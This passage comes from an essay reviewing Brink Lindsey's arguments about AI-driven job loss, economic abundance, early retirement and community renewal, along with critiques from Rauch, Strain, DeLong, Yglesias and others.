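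This is much closer to the slow decline Lindsey described than to a collapse. White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 200,000 a year, and at that pace it would take more than 30 years to fall by a fifth. According to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), Anthropic set out three levels of disruption to the American job market and outlined a much faster decline, in which AI could eliminate a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. That would mean losing about 1.6 million jobs a year, eight times the recent rate.

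Some white-collar industries have also kept growing while shedding jobs since late 2022, as manufacturing did earlier. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) documents this in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce more than 40 percent of American GDP.

How much of this is due to AI is unclear. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports their warning, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the decline began before many companies could have reorganised around AI. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before the pandemic.

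The figures for beginners point more directly to AI. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. McAfee cited research by Brynjolfsson that found the same pattern, with demand for new graduates weakest in the occupations most exposed to AI. He suggested that beginners suffer first because employers have to train them before they are much use. He added that economists still dispute the finding.

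The change is already abrupt for some graduates. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as tough as in a major recession. When companies shrink by not hiring, people who already have jobs may see a gradual decline over decades, while those looking for their first job face something like a slump. Lindsey's comparison with factory workers does not capture this difference between generations.

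Cowen also expects a long decline, and he expects it to reach the top of the professions. He thinks roughly two thirds of the well-educated, rule-following people who now prosper in law, finance and consulting could lose their position over 20 or 25 years. They would still find work, but for perhaps $300,000 a year instead of $1.5 million. He rejects predictions of mass unemployment and expects many new jobs collecting data for AI and running experiments. If he is right, AI could hurt many of the educated winners in Lindsey's crisis of inclusion without helping the people below them.

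### Writing about policy without a forecast

The blogger Matthew Yglesias, also a senior fellow at Niskanen, has found it harder than Lindsey to write despite the uncertainty. In *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* (Slow Boring, February 2026), he describes an article he gave up on. Schools could once hire many talented women because other professions largely excluded them. He reasoned that if AI sharply reduces demand for lawyers and accountants, more talented people might become teachers again. But AI might also make a traditional education less valuable, and it would keep changing during the years the shift would take. He concluded that almost every debate about medium-term policy turns into an argument about the future of AI.

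In the rest of the post, as DeLong (2026) summarises it in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, Yglesias does not know whether AI will level off as one more important invention or become a superintelligence that dominates the future. He had already listed a slowdown, a singularity and global doom as possibilities in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, where he also complained that Vice President JD Vance praised AI in the abstract without engaging with its specific downsides.

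DeLong has no patience with the writer's block. He sees little evidence that AI will rapidly overturn society, and he regards language models as very useful tools for searching what humanity already knows. He argues that giving up doesn't help, because people will still have to deal with the problems of the next decade. His description of the tools seems too modest after the autumn's proofs, but his practical point still holds, because a government has to decide how to train teachers or license banks whether or not anyone can forecast AI.

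Lindsey told his son that Yglesias's difficulty also applied to his own speculations, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in 10 or 15 years or how far it will have spread by then. He has kept writing because what people should do with their wealth does not depend on timing. On 18 February, the day Yglesias's post appeared, Lindsey published an essay titled "Superhuman AI would bring the permanent problem front and center".

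## What Lindsey thinks abundance is for

In the February essay, Lindsey returns to a question he first took up in 2023, when ChatGPT had revived old fears of mass unemployment. In "What are humans for?", he accepts that there will always be useful work because people will always want more things. But he thinks some of that work could become worth so little that doing it no longer pays.

Lindsey uses the horse as a precedent. After cars, trucks and tractors arrived, a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Employers got rid of their horses, and the horse population fell sharply.

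For people, the equivalent of the cost of feed is the social minimum, the living standard that a society guarantees whether or not a person can work. Someone whose work is worth less than that has no financial reason to take a job. Lindsey thinks many less-skilled men have already reached this point. In 1960, 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, but by the time he wrote, only 89 percent did. He considers this technological unemployment, although people rarely call it that.

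The comparison with horses is imperfect because the social minimum rises as a country gets richer, so a man can fall below it even if his work is worth as much as ever. Lindsey blames both automation and rising incomes for the decline, but he doesn't say how much each contributed.

In 2023 he bet that AI would create many new jobs but would, on balance, weaken people's attachment to paid work, especially at the bottom of the labour market. By February 2026 he was also worried about people near the top. According to Personal Learnings' *The Permanent Problem*, a reader's guide to his essays, he argues that if AI automates office work, the crisis of inclusion will reach professionals, and the political upheaval will get worse because they are articulate and organised. Lindsey also thinks that professionals who feel existential dread about AI are confusing their own status with the meaning of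 existence.

### Convenience or capability

Lindsey compares the choices that AI will force on people to a manufacturer's decision about whether to make a part or buy it. Buying is often cheaper at first, but a company that makes its own parts may develop skills that prove useful later. Similarly, people save time when they hand a task to a machine, but they lose abilities they stop using. He thinks much of what matters in life depends on abilities that take years of effort to develop. If people always choose convenience, he expects "WALL-E-fication", after the 2008 film in which machines wait on passive, overweight humans.

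He thinks people were making this choice badly long before ChatGPT. In the August podcast episode *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*, Lindsey (2026) explains how this weakened family and community life. Children used to help on the farm and look after their ageing parents. Spouses were partners in production, and neighbours helped each other through bad times. Markets and the welfare state have taken over most of these functions, so friends and relatives now compete with commercial entertainment for people's time.

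Lindsey answers the question in the 2023 title by saying that humans are for "making and taking care of other human beings and enjoying their company", and for exploring the world and using what they learn. He hopes they will restore damaged ecosystems and eventually carry life to other planets. He calls these beliefs statements of faith, and says machines may help with all of this as long as the purpose is to enrich human experience.

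The answer is more convincing for care than for exploration. Most children want their own parents, however good a machine is at parenting. But a scientist who knows that a machine could have made the same discovery sooner may find it hard to feel needed. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what is left for people when machines can do everything else. She finds this less comforting, and writes that anyone who realises what it means will give "two cheers for the American work ethic".

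### The next level of rich

In late 2025 Lindsey published two essays on how economic growth could make people freer. The first is about the American abundance movement, which campaigns against rules and institutions that keep essential goods scarce. The journalist Derek Thompson proposed an "abundance agenda" in 2022 and later wrote the bestseller *Abundance* with Ezra Klein.

In *Abundance of what?*, Lindsey (2025) lists the movement's three main concerns. Zoning rules restrict housing, permit requirements slow clean energy construction, and American roads and railways cost several times as much per mile as those in other advanced countries. He thinks the usual causes are powerful insiders who use regulation to limit competition, and governments that have imposed too many procedures on themselves.

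Lindsey doesn't want more of everything. He quotes Yglesias's warning that cheap alcohol and easy sports gambling do harm, and he has similar worries about AI. Students use it to avoid learning, and some lonely people have become hooked on chatbots. He fears that companies competing for attention will make AI a source of "mass brain rot", as they did with social media.

Lindsey thinks the movement needs a goal that would excite ordinary people, and he proposes freedom from a lifetime of paid employment. If housing, transport, energy and health care became cheap enough, people could pay for a comfortable retirement by working a fraction of the hours they work today. Many would retire in their thirties or forties, and others would work part-time or occasionally. He calls this "the next level of rich". He doubts better jobs could achieve the same thing, because he no longer expects the overall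 quality of jobs to keep improving.

### Lincoln's "free labor"

In the second essay, *Back to the future*, Lindsey (2025) contrasts this future with two common fears, labelled "bang" and "whimper". In the "bang", AI and robots eliminate most jobs and leave people in hardship. In the "whimper", a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) prevents the hardship, but people sink into idleness. Lindsey wants people to leave work by choice, because machines have made them rich enough.

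Lindsey's model is the "free labor" ideal of Abraham Lincoln and other early Republicans. In the early United States, many people thought wage workers were unfree because they had to obey a master. Lincoln saw wage work as a first step. A penniless beginner would save his wages, buy tools or land, and then work for himself.

Industrialisation displaced this ideal. Workers submitted to foremen and dangerous conditions, and in exchange mass production eventually lifted them out of poverty. Lindsey thinks that was a good bargain when people were poor, but that higher incomes now mostly buy extra comforts and entertainment. He would keep capitalism and make employment a phase of life, like schooling.

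People who had saved enough would become the "proprietors" of their own homes and communities. About 15 to 20 percent of workers are now based at home, up from a low of about 2 percent. Lindsey would encourage home-based work by relaxing the zoning rules that restrict home businesses. People who don't need to live near a workplace could live near friends and family, and share the care of children and elderly relatives. He also hopes they would have more children.

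In this plan, AI mainly helps at home. Lindsey imagines people building houses with 3D printers and robots, and using AI for child care, schooling and elder care. The plan does not depend on superhuman AI, because the goods that must become cheaper are largely physical and many of the obstacles are legal.

This is in some tension with his account of why communities declined. If neighbours grew apart because markets and governments took over the things they used to do for one another, a robot that looks after children could push them further apart. Lindsey would have to answer that people should sometimes refuse the robot's help, as in his make-or-buy choice.

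### Could people save enough?

Lindsey gives no figures for how long people would need to work, but a simple calculation makes early retirement look possible. Suppose a worker invests all savings at 4 percent a year after inflation, and retires when the returns cover living costs permanently. If *s* is the share of pay saved, then

years of work = ln(1/s) / ln(1.04)

The following figures ignore taxes and assume that pay stays the same.

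| Share of pay spent today | Years of work at today's costs | Years of work if living costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never able to retire | 18 |
| 90% | 59 | 15 |
| 80% | 41 | 13 |
| 60% | 23 | 9 |

Lower costs let the worker save more each year and retire on a smaller fund. Someone who starts work at 22 and spends 90 percent of their pay could retire at 37 instead of 81 if costs halved.

The argument is weakest in assuming that wages won't fall along with living costs. If AI halved both, the worker would save the same share as before and retire no sooner. In 2023 Lindsey himself thought AI would probably weaken the position of low-paid workers, the people he most wants to free from bad jobs. Anyone whose work is already worth less than the social minimum will have nothing to save.

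His historical example, the Homestead Act of 1862, points to the same problem. The act offered free western land so that city workers could become independent farmers, but only about a quarter of the land went to actual homesteaders. Speculators and companies took most of the rest, and most poor city workers had neither the farming skills nor the money for equipment.

More capable AI would make ownership of the machines more important. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI able to replace labour would entrench those who already have power and give society less reason to care about everyone else. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* discusses a related argument that, in a world where robots build better robots, wealth would belong to those who save the most and invest for the long run.

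If these arguments are right, Lindsey's advice to save is sound for people who can still earn good wages but doesn't help those who reach adulthood after wages have collapsed. His plan therefore works best if AI spreads slowly, as he expects, and lowers the cost of living before it lowers pay.

### Why he rejects a basic income

A basic income would reach people who cannot save. Lindsey objects that it would make them completely dependent on the government. He doubts that democracies are stable enough, or their finances sound enough, for people to rely on them for everything. He also thinks modern surveillance would make abuse very tempting. Some supporters of a basic income share his idea of freedom and point out that the payments would make people less dependent on employers. Lindsey replies that people would only be exchanging dependence on employers for dependence on the government.

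He does accept some government help. In a footnote, he suggests one-time grants of "basic capital" or wage subsidies for people in low-paid jobs, and compares them to the free land of the Homestead Act. He prefers these because they are temporary or conditional.

A large enough grant would look a lot like a basic income. At a 4 percent return, $500,000 would pay $20,000 a year. The owner would have the advantage of not worrying that the next government might cancel the payments, but could lose the money in a bad investment and would still depend on the government to protect property. Grants of that size would also require the large-scale redistribution that Lindsey hopes to avoid. He can rely mainly on private savings only if most people can still earn enough to save.

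### What people do with free time

Lindsey wants far more people to stop working, but some of the evidence he cites makes that harder to defend. He told Rauch that people who don't work have about five extra hours a day, and that the long-term jobless tend to spend them sleeping and watching television.

Yglesias gives a reason to be more hopeful in *100 years of increasing leisure* (Slow Boring, March 2026). He describes a 2012 study that found unemployed Germans became much happier when they reached retirement age, although their material circumstances had not changed. Yglesias concludes that it is much better to be known as retired than as unemployed. That supports Lindsey's idea of "graduating" from work, but a 37-year-old may not get the same respect as a retiree. Yglesias says most people would look down on a childless man who worked 20 hours a week so he could play video games.

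Yglesias also defends Keynes's forecast of more leisure, because people now spend more years in school and many more in retirement. The extra leisure came in this form partly because many jobs are hard to split between two part-time workers. He admits that saving leisure for old age is unfair to people who die young and does little for parents of small children. Lindsey's early retirees would have their free time while their children were young.

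Yglesias would love a robot that cleaned the house every day, because it would turn unpaid drudgery into leisure, whereas Lindsey wants more productive work to move back into the home.

The historical evidence on wealthy people who did not work is mixed. *Post-Work (2026)*, a blog post about an earlier article by Yglesias, says he took encouragement from the landed gentry in 19th-century novels, who sometimes used their idle time well. DeLong, in *The Permanent Problem of the Human Race*, points out that Keynes knew this class and thought most of them had "failed disastrously". Keynes was describing people with an independent income but no "associations or duties or ties", which fits Lindsey's view that savings alone are not enough. DeLong thinks societies will need to create other respected roles besides retirement, study and raising children.

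A more modest option is to share the extra leisure among people who still have jobs. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok suggests declaring an "AI dividend" and adding public holidays. Cutting total work by 40 percent could mean 40 percent unemployment or a three-day week for everyone. So far AI has not reliably given its users more free time. Fortune cites a University of California, Berkeley study in which technology workers who used AI felt more capable but also busier.

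### The reviewers and Lindsey's reply

Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts the book's diagnosis and its remedy. In *Let's Not Grant the Postliberal Critique of Market Liberalism*, published in The UnPopulist, he compares the book to Philip Slater's *The Pursuit of Loneliness*, a 1970 bestseller that also called for a new culture to cure an unhappy, prosperous America. Rauch thinks the country's troubles in the 1970s had more to do with bad policy and leadership. If society really were falling apart, he writes, scattered close-knit communities could not save it. He wrote "Good grief!" in the margin when he reached Lindsey's call for a spiritual awakening, but he still thinks some of the ideas could improve modern life.

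Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, denies that affluence has caused people to live badly. In *Michael Strain thinks the struggle for subsistence and the struggle to flourish*, he also argues that the economic problem will probably never be solved, because people keep adding to what they consider necessary. George Washington was very rich, but he died in 1799 of a throat ailment that doctors could now treat easily.

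This is a serious problem for economic independence. If people's idea of a decent life becomes more expensive as fast as technology makes goods cheaper, they will not save a larger share of their pay or retire earlier. Lindsey partly accepts this, since he says the social minimum rises with a country's wealth. Yglesias's figures on lifetime leisure suggest the effect is limited, because people have taken some of their gains as free time.

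Strain also cites generative AI as evidence that capitalism is still innovative, and says even the most pessimistic forecasts expect a noticeable rise in productivity growth. The claim about forecasts is too strong, since Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of that rise was close to zero.

Both reviewers compared Lindsey's diagnosis to those of the post-liberals, right-wing intellectuals who think liberal modernity was a mistake from the start. Lindsey replied in February 2026 that he sees today's troubles as unintended results of a great success, the defeat of mass poverty. He divides centrist liberals into "brokenists" like himself, who think populism is a misguided response to serious problems, and "anti-brokenists", who think people have lost the ability to cope with ordinary ones. He had expected critics to attack economic independence and was surprised that they attacked his diagnosis. He answers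 the post-liberal comparison well, but he doesn't answer Strain's point about necessities or Rauch's doubts about small communities.

DeLong took Lindsey's side. In *Assessing Brink Lindsey's "the Permanent Problem"*, he compares Lindsey to Alexis de Tocqueville, the 19th-century French writer who worried about the power of majorities and large-scale industry over individuals. In DeLong's reading, Lindsey wants to use the wealth capitalism creates to rebuild families, communities and associations in which people have some control over their lives. DeLong has twice put off saying whether he thinks this would work.

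By August, Rauch had moved closer to Lindsey's view, telling him that a lack of meaning and fulfilment did seem to be one cause of public discontent. But he still thought Lindsey's account contained too much "economism". He said that most factory jobs had always been miserable, and he put more of the blame on politics and on churches that had failed their members. Lindsey replied that factory workers had at least seen their living standards rise quickly and had belonged to close communities. He agreed that the solution was mainly cultural, and although he is not religious, he found it hard to imagine a recovery without religion.

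Glock (2026), in *'The Permanent Problem' Review*, objects that capitalism does not stop anyone from planting a community garden or moving into shared housing, yet few people do, even among those who share Lindsey's views. Lindsey can reply that zoning rules and full-time jobs make this difficult, and that his proposals would reduce both obstacles. Even so, most people may prefer their privacy. Lindsey told Rauch that he hopes to spend the coming years looking for people who are already rebuilding community life, such as Phil Levin, whose business helps people buy or build homes with their friends and families.
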